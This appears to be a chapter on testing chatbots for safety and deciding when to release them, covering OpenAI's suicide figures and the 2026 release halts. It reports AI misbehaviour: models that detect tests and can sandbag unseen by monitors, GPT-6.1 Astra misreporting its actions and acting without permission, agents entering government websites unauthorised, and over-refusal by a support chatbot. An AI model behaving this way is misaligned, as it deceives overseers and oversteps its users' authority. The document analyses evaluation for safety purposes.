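| BlenderBot, small version | 1.1% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 19.4% |
| BlenderBot, large version | 2.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| DialoGPT | 8.9% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Kuki, which runs largely on hand-written rules | 6.1% | 9.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |

Four of the five chatbots seem to behave better when people are trying to provoke them than when people are simply abusive. The tools may be part of the reason, because people who set out to provoke a chatbot tend to write more subtly, and a tool can miss a subtle insult in the reply. On 500 messages that people had labelled, the classifier caught 49% of the unsafe ones and the word list caught 7%. The classifier also wrongly flagged some harmless remarks, such as a chatbot saying it preferred whiskey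 to wine.

The test for the yea-sayer effect used 510 insulting statements about social groups, with each insult phrased in three ways. One tool treated words such as "not" and "don't" as a sign that the chatbot disagreed. But more than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree with the insult. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) compared the tools with human judgements of 75 replies and found essentially no correlation for the tool that looked for these words. A classifier that read the reply in context did best, with a correlation of 0.61.

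The kit did not cover the impostor effect, which is often the most dangerous of the three, because its developers found no suitable tool to test for unsafe advice.

Developers now have such tests, but the results depend heavily on who wrote the questions. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran several published test sets on three GPT-5 models without the safeguards that surround ChatGPT. On a 2023 set of plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, all three models answered safely every time. On self-harm questions from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, the same models gave harmful replies 12%, 44% and 29% of the time, so a developer could truthfully report either result.

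### Human ratings

People can judge context better than a word list can. For their "integration tests", Dinan and colleagues adopted the method of human rating that Xu and colleagues had used to compare safeguards. Raters decided whether the chatbot's last reply was "OK" to send in a friendly conversation with a stranger.

A polite change of subject passes this test even if the user has just said they want to die. The raters may also differ from the product's eventual users. These tests were in English, and most of the labelled data came from workers in the United States. Small changes to the instructions or the rating page can alter the results considerably, so a score of 95% from one team and 90% from another may not mean that the first system is safer.

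### Simulated users and red teaming

A fixed test usually scores one reply, but the worst known conversations went wrong over hundreds of messages. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI said it needed to improve its safeguards in long conversations, among other things. It now also tests its models with simulated users. One AI model plays a person in distress and responds to what the chat model writes, while another checks the chat model's replies against OpenAI's policies.

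OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies in these simulated conversations that broke no self-harm policy: 84.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 97.6% for GPT-5.2, 92.4% for GPT-5.3 and 91.3% for GPT-5.5. These are shares of messages, so they can make a conversation look safer than it is. If each of ten replies independently had a 91.3% chance of being acceptable, about 40% of conversations would contain no violation. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would raise that share.

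A simulated user can react to the system, but it can only be as inventive as the model playing it. One real person in Stamatis and colleagues' study had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, something a tester would be unlikely to think of. The safety classifier missed later messages in this code, though the chat model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The attackers can be employees, outside specialists or other AI models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read each answer and adjusted their approach. It counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt in a series. This is a demanding standard, because an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. OpenAI also tried attackers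 it had not used in training, since a model may have learned to resist only the attackers it was trained against.

Red teaming is a good way to establish that a fault exists, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary users will run into it, because they don't behave like attackers. When an attack fails, the attackers may only have lacked the right idea.

### Small trials and replayed conversations

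A trial with a small audience, like the one Dinan and colleagues suggested for a demo, shows how real people use the system. Companies with an existing product can run an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one.

Trials like these can reveal confusing features and common mistakes, but they measure rare mistakes poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that its A/B results on mental health have "wide error bars", because bad replies are very rare and the tests were fairly small. For GPT-5.1 Instant, difficult test cases suggested the model had become slightly worse at handling signs of psychosis or mania, while early live data suggested a slight improvement, in which OpenAI had little statistical confidence.

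Developers can get more data by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grading model labels it. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to see how well the test predicted the model's behavior.

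They compared this method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by at least half, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The usual tests did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A better score on the usual tests may therefore be weak evidence that the product has become safer in ordinary use.

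For GPT-5.4, replay did not forecast significantly better overall than assuming that nothing would change. In its worst forecast, the rate of one kind of misbehaviour was 1.7 per 100,000 cases, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, such as how the model's tools worked. Engineers may be able to fix these differences. Replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show where the conversation would have gone next.

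### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect that a conversation is a test, perhaps because the scenario is too neat, and behave differently when they do. A good score may then not show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

OpenAI looks for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Some models write about how they will be graded or monitored. But researchers can count only what a model writes down, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor. When instructed to do badly on tests deliberately, Astra could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra does so without being instructed to. After the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

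More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test much less often in replayed conversations than in traditional tests, and about as often as in real use.

### OpenAI's figures on suicide

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users may be in crisis, along with test results for an updated version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors had helped over the previous few months by writing ideal replies, rating replies from different models and advising on what a good reply should contain.

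OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week.

The estimate is rough, partly because even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one in every 1,000 users who were not at risk, it would add almost 800,000 people to the count. It could also miss people who hint at suicide without mentioning it. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and said its estimates might change substantially.

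The updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 suicide and self-harm test cases, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5. An automatic grader produced these scores. OpenAI chose the cases because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives different scores for self-harm. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87% to 93% for cases about a user's intentions and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions. The difference may arise because the addendum's scores reflect only whether a reply avoided forbidden content, while the 91% figure is for replies that met OpenAI's full standard.

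Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o, the older default. Across 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model. This supports the automatic scores, though GPT-4o is older than the model behind the 77% figure.

Any two experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two experts each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time. A score of 91% therefore means that the automatic grader marked 91% of replies as meeting OpenAI's written standard, and a different panel of psychiatrists might have written a somewhat different standard.

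Disagreement among experts probably matters less for the worst replies. Experts may reasonably disagree about whether a chat system should give a helpline number immediately or ask another question first, but hardly any would approve of it giving a suicidal person a suicide method.

OpenAI also estimated that undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm in real traffic had fallen by 65%, but it did not give the starting rate. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would still leave 42,000 undesirable replies weekly, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200.

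#### Newer figures

OpenAI has published newer test scores but apparently no newer estimate of how many users are at risk. When OpenAI described its mental health work again in February 2026, it didn't update the 0.15% estimate. If that share still holds, it would mean 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in difficult suicide and self-harm cases where the danger emerged over one long conversation. Where the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI didn't publish the scores behind these percentages.

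The results from the simulated conversations were less encouraging, since GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3%, below GPT-5.2's 97.6%. The 91.3% can't be compared with the 91% from October because OpenAI used different cases and a different scoring method.

### What a clean run of tests can rule out

As with the therapy chatbot trial, a clean run of tests can miss a rare failure by luck. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is

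$$(1-p)^n$$

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate, assuming each has one such conversation.

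| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Upper limit on failures a week |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 in 60 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | about 4 |

So even after 10,000 clean tests, there could be as many as 360 failures a week, though the true number may be much lower. A developer would need about 36,000 clean tests to show by this method that there are fewer than 100 failures a week.

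The tests also have to be of the right conversations. Ten thousand clean chats about recipes and homework would show almost nothing about suicide.

Test cases also have to be independent. Stamatis and colleagues asked each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, so each model gave 3,000 answers, but to only 30 different questions. GPT-5.1 directly answered the six questions that clinicians considered riskiest 13.7% of the time. Nearly all of those direct answers were to a single question, which it answered directly 81 times out of 100. If the team had left that question out, they would have found that the model almost never answered the riskiest questions directly, however many times they repeated the other five.

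The grader must also detect failures. One that catches only 49% of them, like Dinan and colleagues' classifier, roughly doubles the upper limit on the failure rate. After 10,000 tests with no detected failures, the limit would be about 6 in 10,000, or 730 people a week.

#### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Developers may be able to learn more from a limited number of test queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They therefore estimate how close each query comes to producing a failure, even if the model's answer was fine.

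For each query they estimate the probability $p$ of a harmful answer, for instance by sampling many answers, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to predict $\psi_n$, the score that only one query in $n$ will exceed:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\psi_n + b$$

Extending the line lets testers forecast the worst query among 100,000 after testing only 1,000. In one set of experiments on dangerous requests, the team used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

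That is impressive for an event the testers have never seen, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the estimate is 360 failures, the true number could be 36 or 3,600. The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as the testers did before it, and a single unusual query among the top ten can shift the whole line.

### Why 9% of 1.2 million is the wrong answer

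The updated GPT-5 failed 9% of test cases, but OpenAI picked those conversations because models were likely to get them wrong. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore probably lower, and multiplying 9% by 1.2 million does not show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week.

To get a real failure rate, one would need to know what share $h$ of real conversations are as hard as the test cases, and how often the model fails in the rest. If that second rate is $e$, the overall rate is

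$$0.09h + e(1-h)$$

Suppose the model fails in one in 10,000 of the easier conversations. There would be about 1,200 failures a week if 1% of real conversations are as hard as the test cases, and about 21,700 if 20% are. OpenAI hasn't published the failure rate in easier conversations or the share of conversations that are hard, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual number.

A "failure" in this test can also be anything from clumsy wording to dangerous information, so even a correct total would be a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

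Stamatis and colleagues checked real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. They ran an AI judge four times on each of 20,000 sampled conversations, and it flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Clinicians read those that Ash's safety classifier had not also flagged. They found three in which someone mentioned self-harm and got no crisis resources, and none in which someone at risk of suicide went without them.

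The researchers report that failure rates were far higher in the test sets than in real use. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the test sets measured whether Ash gave harmful or direct answers, while the audit checked whether users got crisis resources. One test's overall rate also counted direct answers to harmless factual questions, such as requests for national statistics. Ash declined to directly answer almost 95% of the lowest-risk questions, so its low score on that test partly reflects over-refusal.

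The three missed cases amount to 0.015% of all conversations, but most of those conversations had nothing to do with self-harm. Among the 800 flagged conversations, the rate is 0.38%. Even that is a lower bound, because clinicians never saw the conversations that the AI judge missed. By the rule of three, finding no missed suicide risk among at most 800 relevant conversations is still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.4%.

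### Who should test and for how long

The developer has to do much of the testing because only it has the unreleased model and the records of how people use the current one. But OpenAI also wrote the standard for a good reply, chose the cases and built the grader, so a mistaken idea of a good reply could affect all three. Outside testers may notice what the company didn't think to measure, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did when it counted the crisis resources in ChatGPT's replies to teenagers.

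OpenAI has hired outside specialists, including the AI security testing company Gray Swan, to attack its models. Williams and colleagues repeated their replay method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the forecasts were weaker but still informative. A university or regulator could therefore test several companies' models this way without private data, if it had access to the models before release. For tests about crises, clinicians should help set the standard, and people who have been through a crisis should judge whether the replies would have helped.

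No fixed number of weeks would suit every release. If a trial has 100,000 users and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal intent each week, the developer will see about 150 relevant conversations a week and need more than a year to collect 10,000. With a million users it would need about seven weeks, but a trial that large would already be a sizeable release. Testing with replayed and simulated conversations is much faster. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every conversation, a team of 20 could review 10,000 in about two weeks.

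Dependence takes longer to appear, so a new companion feature probably needs a trial of at least several weeks. The developer also needs time to fix the problems it finds and run the tests again, because the first round is of little use otherwise. Critics have accused OpenAI of rushing its testing.

### What result should stop a release

Dinan and colleagues warned that even the best score on their tests was not enough to justify a release. Developers can more easily say which results should prevent a release, and they should decide this before seeing the scores, when they have less reason to explain away a bad one.

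OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant although it did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore (0.703, down from 0.867) and sexual content (0.806, down from 0.857). OpenAI wrote that it tests models without safeguards to make sure they meet its "safety bar", but gave no number for that bar. It added a safeguard against graphic erotic content and further restrictions for users it believed to be under 18. Those measures may have been enough, but readers of the system card can't tell, because it doesn't give scores with the safeguards on.

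Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. On sexual content involving minors, four successive Instant models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810. The latest drop was not statistically significant, so OpenAI described the new model as comparable to its predecessor. But a test with too few cases will often miss a real decline, and several small declines add up. A fixed minimum score, or a comparison with the best earlier model, would catch a gradual decline.

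For a system that will talk to people in crisis, a reasonable rule would stop the release if:

- the system gives a suicidal user a method in a realistic conversation, until the developer has found the cause and tested a fix on new cases
- the upper limit on serious failures, multiplied by the expected number of such conversations, exceeds a number the developer has published in advance
- the model scores below a fixed minimum on a serious harm, unless tests of the complete product show that another safeguard makes up for it
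- the developer has too few relevant tests to calculate a useful limit.

The second condition requires a company to state how many serious failures it would accept. Companies will dislike doing this, but they accept some number whenever they release a system, even if nobody has worked it out. A company should also consider the model already in use when it sets the number. If that model fails 1,000 people a week and tests show that its replacement would fail at most 360, holding the replacement back until it is perfect would leave more people in danger.

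## Deciding whether to release, to whom and how fast

A stopping rule determines which systems a developer holds back. If a system passes, the developer still has to decide who gets it first and how quickly to release it to everyone else. OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing a system early and using what is learned from public use to improve it. Critics object that this leaves the public to do the testing.

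### The case for releasing early

Real use reveals faults that tests miss. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods and monitored what happened. The model behaved in ways that the tests had not predicted, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI halted access, studied the failures, wrote new tests based on them and then restored limited use.

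But OpenAI learned all this from a small trial inside the company. Supporters of early release can reply that staff are a poor substitute for the public. None of them are young teenagers, few are likely to talk to the system all night during a manic episode, and there are too few of them to reveal rare faults. A developer therefore eventually needs users from outside the company, but it can start with a few and watch what happens to them.

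Early release also helps people sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) describes losing his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who can't get a therapist may also lose something by waiting for a chat system. This argument is strongest when nothing similar exists. If people already have a good chat system, they lose much less by waiting a month for a slightly better one.

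Another argument, which Sam Altman made in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), is that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening. If every developer had kept its chat systems private until 2026, schools would have faced far more capable ones with no practice. However, ChatGPT's arrival was gradual only in that the early version was fairly weak, and teachers had only weeks to adapt to it.

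Finally, outsiders can study a system once it is public. Dinan and colleagues could test BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-2 because their developers had published them, but could not test Google's Meena in the same way. A developer can instead give selected researchers early access. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This allows much deeper study than a public website does, but the company chooses who gets in, whereas the Youth AI Safety Institute didn't need OpenAI's permission to open test accounts.

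### The case for waiting

People who use a new system, or are affected by it, may be taking part in an experiment they never agreed to. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that introducing a technology people have little experience of is in practice an experiment on society, because nobody can know all its effects in advance. A company needs no ethics committee's approval to release a general chatbot that millions will use for therapy, though a university would normally need it to try a therapy chatbot on 300 people.

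Defenders of early release point out that users choose to sign up, and that people try new products all the time. This is a good argument for adults who understand the risks, but it doesn't work for teachers who have to mark essays students wrote with the system, or for users who don't know that long conversations can weaken its safeguards.

Some harm is also permanent. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a downloadable model to run more safety tests, because it could not retract the weights once people had them, according to a summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). It published the model the next month. Delay can do permanent harm too, if someone dies who would have found help in a conversation. Even so, a developer that waits can still release the system later, but it can't reverse a death caused by releasing too soon.

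Competition makes it harder to delay a release. Fortune (2026) described two leading AI companies as competing to look careful while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable rival. A company that expects a rival to launch next week has a strong reason to skip the last round of tests.

Anthropic has cited the same competition as a reason not to pause alone. Its earlier safety policy required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment, according to PC Gamer. In the new policy, quoted by Futurism, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

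This is partly right, since Anthropic's restraint can't protect anyone from another company's chatbot. But any company can use the argument to excuse any release. It also works only if the careful company's product replaces a more dangerous one. A company that launches early may instead add another dangerous product and push its rivals to hurry. The argument is more convincing as a case for rules that bind every developer.

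### How open a release is and how many people it reaches

Towards the open end of Solaiman's six-level scale, outsiders can audit a system more easily, but its developer has less control over misuse.

Openness also affects who has power. If only a few wealthy companies can run and study the best systems, they decide for everyone else what counts as an acceptable reply. Solaiman notes that these companies are often in Western countries, although people use their systems worldwide. Researchers disagree about whether professionals should bear ethical responsibility for what others do with a system they have released. In one survey of language researchers, about half thought they should.

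Of the language models announced between 2018 and 2022, those with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while large companies mostly kept the powerful ones closed. The companies may have done so out of caution, but closed models are also easier to sell.

The scale describes what outsiders can do with a system, not how many people it reaches. ChatGPT is more closed than BLOOM, the fully open research model, but has affected far more people. A developer therefore has to decide separately how many users to admit.

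Suppose a fault seriously harms a share $q$ of users each week. The developer notices it after $m$ cases and then needs $T$ weeks to fix it. If the system has $N$ users, the number harmed is roughly

$$m + NqT$$

If a fault harms one user in 100,000 each week, the developer notices it after 20 cases and the fix takes another two weeks, it will harm about 40 people in a release to a million users and about 20,000 in a release to a billion. The larger release would produce the first 20 cases in about 20 minutes instead of two weeks, but noticing the fault sooner would prevent little of the harm because the fix would take just as long. In practice, someone also has to recognise the cases and report them.

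This is the main reason to widen access in steps. They help only if each lasts long enough for harm to appear and if the early users resemble the later ones. A trial with software companies won't reveal much about how the system affects lonely teenagers. Solaiman says no standard interval exists and that serious research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

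OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so at first it released only the smallest version, which had 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights followed in May, August and November.

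*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that between these steps OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily the model's text could deceive people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could detect text from versions of the model retrained on a particular subject. Cornell's work suggested that each increase in size added less to the model's ability to fool readers, which made the final step look less risky.

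OpenAI's staff also watched online forums known for disinformation and hate. Some people there talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The team found no large-scale misuse. Forum posts are weak evidence about criminal gangs or governments, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, and several governments had experimented with such models. It is also impossible to tell whether the delay prevented misuse or there would have been little anyway.

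Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions. After talking to researchers, a student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish a copy, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rely on secrecy. A staged release can allow a few months for research, as it did here, but only while others can't easily reproduce the system.

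#### Google's caution over Meena and LaMDA

Google did not release Meena, its 2020 chat model. Its researchers had measured whether replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, and Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people. They published no comparable score for safety, so outsiders could not judge how far Meena was from being fit to release. Facebook published the weights of its chat model, BlenderBot, three months later despite the model's faults.

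In May 2021 Google presented LaMDA, a more capable successor. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly turned down two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who wanted to give outsiders access to the chatbot. In at least one case the executives said the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. In August 2022 Google opened a narrow public trial with three demos, one of which limited LaMDA to talking about dogs.

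De Freitas and Shazeer had left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, whose invented characters soon attracted millions of users, including the 14-year-old who later died. Google's caution could not keep that kind of product off the market, but it did prevent whatever harm Google's own chatbot would have done in the years before its release.

That caution weakened once ChatGPT succeeded. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported the next month that a senior manager had overruled a risk evaluation by staff who thought Bard was not ready. The manager said they had not made the decision alone.

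#### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. In the announcement, the company said it wanted feedback and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It also warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers.

Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in February 2023 that staff had been preparing GPT-4, a stronger model, when executives told them to release a chatbot quickly. It came out 13 days later. Some executives worried that a rival would launch first, and they also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Competition and iterative deployment were therefore both reasons to launch, and it's hard to say how much each influenced the decision.

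Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. So at least two companies had held back a capable chatbot by the time OpenAI launched one.

OpenAI's decision was less reckless than it may look in one respect, because it had already offered similar models to software developers for months and knew something about how people misused them. But calling ChatGPT a "research preview" did not limit how many people could use it. OpenAI had opened DALL·E 2, its image generator, to a small group in April 2022 and admitted more people from a waiting list. A waiting list for ChatGPT would still have produced plenty of feedback, and it would have given schools more time to prepare.

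### The halts and pauses of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI's staged releases were much shorter than GPT-2's nine months. In June the Trump administration, worried about cybersecurity, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and the US government had to clear the first customers (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). About two weeks later OpenAI was ready for a general launch (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

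OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give all paying ChatGPT users access within days, according to its announcement, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had strengthened its protections before the launch and had paused some model work in August over these risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days of limited access may reveal a faulty filter, but can't show whether people become dependent on a model.

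#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Users can't correct an action they don't know about, so these faults matter most when an assistant has access to someone's email or bank account.

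Some reports, including *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), called the decision a delay. But Zeff reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

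Scientists who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision. The comparison is helpful, though all brakes fail at some rate. Carmakers also have to meet public standards and a regulator can order a recall, whereas OpenAI set its own standard and judged whether the model had met it.

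Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Barez also warned that OpenAI could train a later model to pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed without removing the cause of the behaviour, so a better score on the same tests would not be enough to show that the problem was fixed.

The halt shows that a leading company can cancel a release shortly before launch. It was probably easier than withholding ChatGPT would have been, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and missed only an improvement to it.

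#### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November Amodei disclosed several delays at Anthropic, which some news reports conflated. The company had paused general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (quoted in CyberScoop). It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

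Separately, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. The six weeks apply to training, while the release pause depends on the classifiers. Without a published standard for the classifiers, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic ends the pause because they have improved or because a competitor has launched something.

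Anthropic paused the release of its next AI model 11 days after completing the largest initial public offering on record, when it had new shareholders to please. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that investors don't always punish caution, although a share price can rise for many reasons.

Pausing alone is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning about developers that do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei writes that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

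Critics doubt this for different reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, which isn't worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the standard, though it doesn't make the pause wrong.

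### A companion that comforts millions and harms a few

Suppose a company is ready to release a companion chatbot. Over a year, it would have 10 million users and make most of them slightly less lonely. It would also contribute to 100 deaths, mostly by agreeing with people who were already at risk. Ethical views differ on what the company should do.

#### Adding up gains and losses

An aggregate-welfare view favours whatever does the most good in total. Some economists measure wellbeing in points of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, multiplied by the number of years they last. Say the chatbot raises users' satisfaction by 0.05 points on average for a year, and each person who dies loses 50 years at 7 points, or 350 in all. The total is

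$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 - 100 \times 350 = 465{,}000$$

The comfort outweighs the deaths by about 14 to one, even though each user gains very little. (This leaves out the grief of families, which would narrow the gap.) But the company should also compare the chatbot with safer versions of it:

| Change | Comfort lost | Deaths prevented | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the role-play and name a helpline when a user mentions suicide | 5,000 | 50 | +12,500 |
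| Limit everyone to an hour a day | 25,000 | 50 | −7,500 |
| Launch three months later | 125,000 | 25 | −116,250 |

On these figures, the company should add the helpline but reject the daily limit. It should delay only if the extra testing would lead to a fix it couldn't find after launch. If that fix saved 50 lives a year, it would take more than six years to make up for the delay.

This seemingly strong case for early release depends on the average comfort users get, which nobody knows. If it is 0.005 points instead of 0.05, the chatbot still does more good than harm, but the same fix makes up for the delay in under three months. If a tenth of users end up half a point less satisfied after months of heavy use, their loss cancels the original 0.05-point gain. A company that takes this view seriously has to measure long-term effects on ordinary users as carefully as it counts deaths.

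#### What the people at risk could object to

On a rights view, the company must be able to justify its decision to each person, including those who fare worst. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon argues that we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

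The daily limit is similar. It saves 50 lives and each user loses almost nothing, so a rights view would support keeping it, even though it lowers the total.

One objection is that we allow cars and vaccines, which also kill a few people while benefiting many. Nobody knows beforehand who will die, and each person may reasonably accept a small risk in return for a benefit to themselves. The average risk of death from this chatbot is 1 in 100,000 a year, far below an American's risk of dying on the road.

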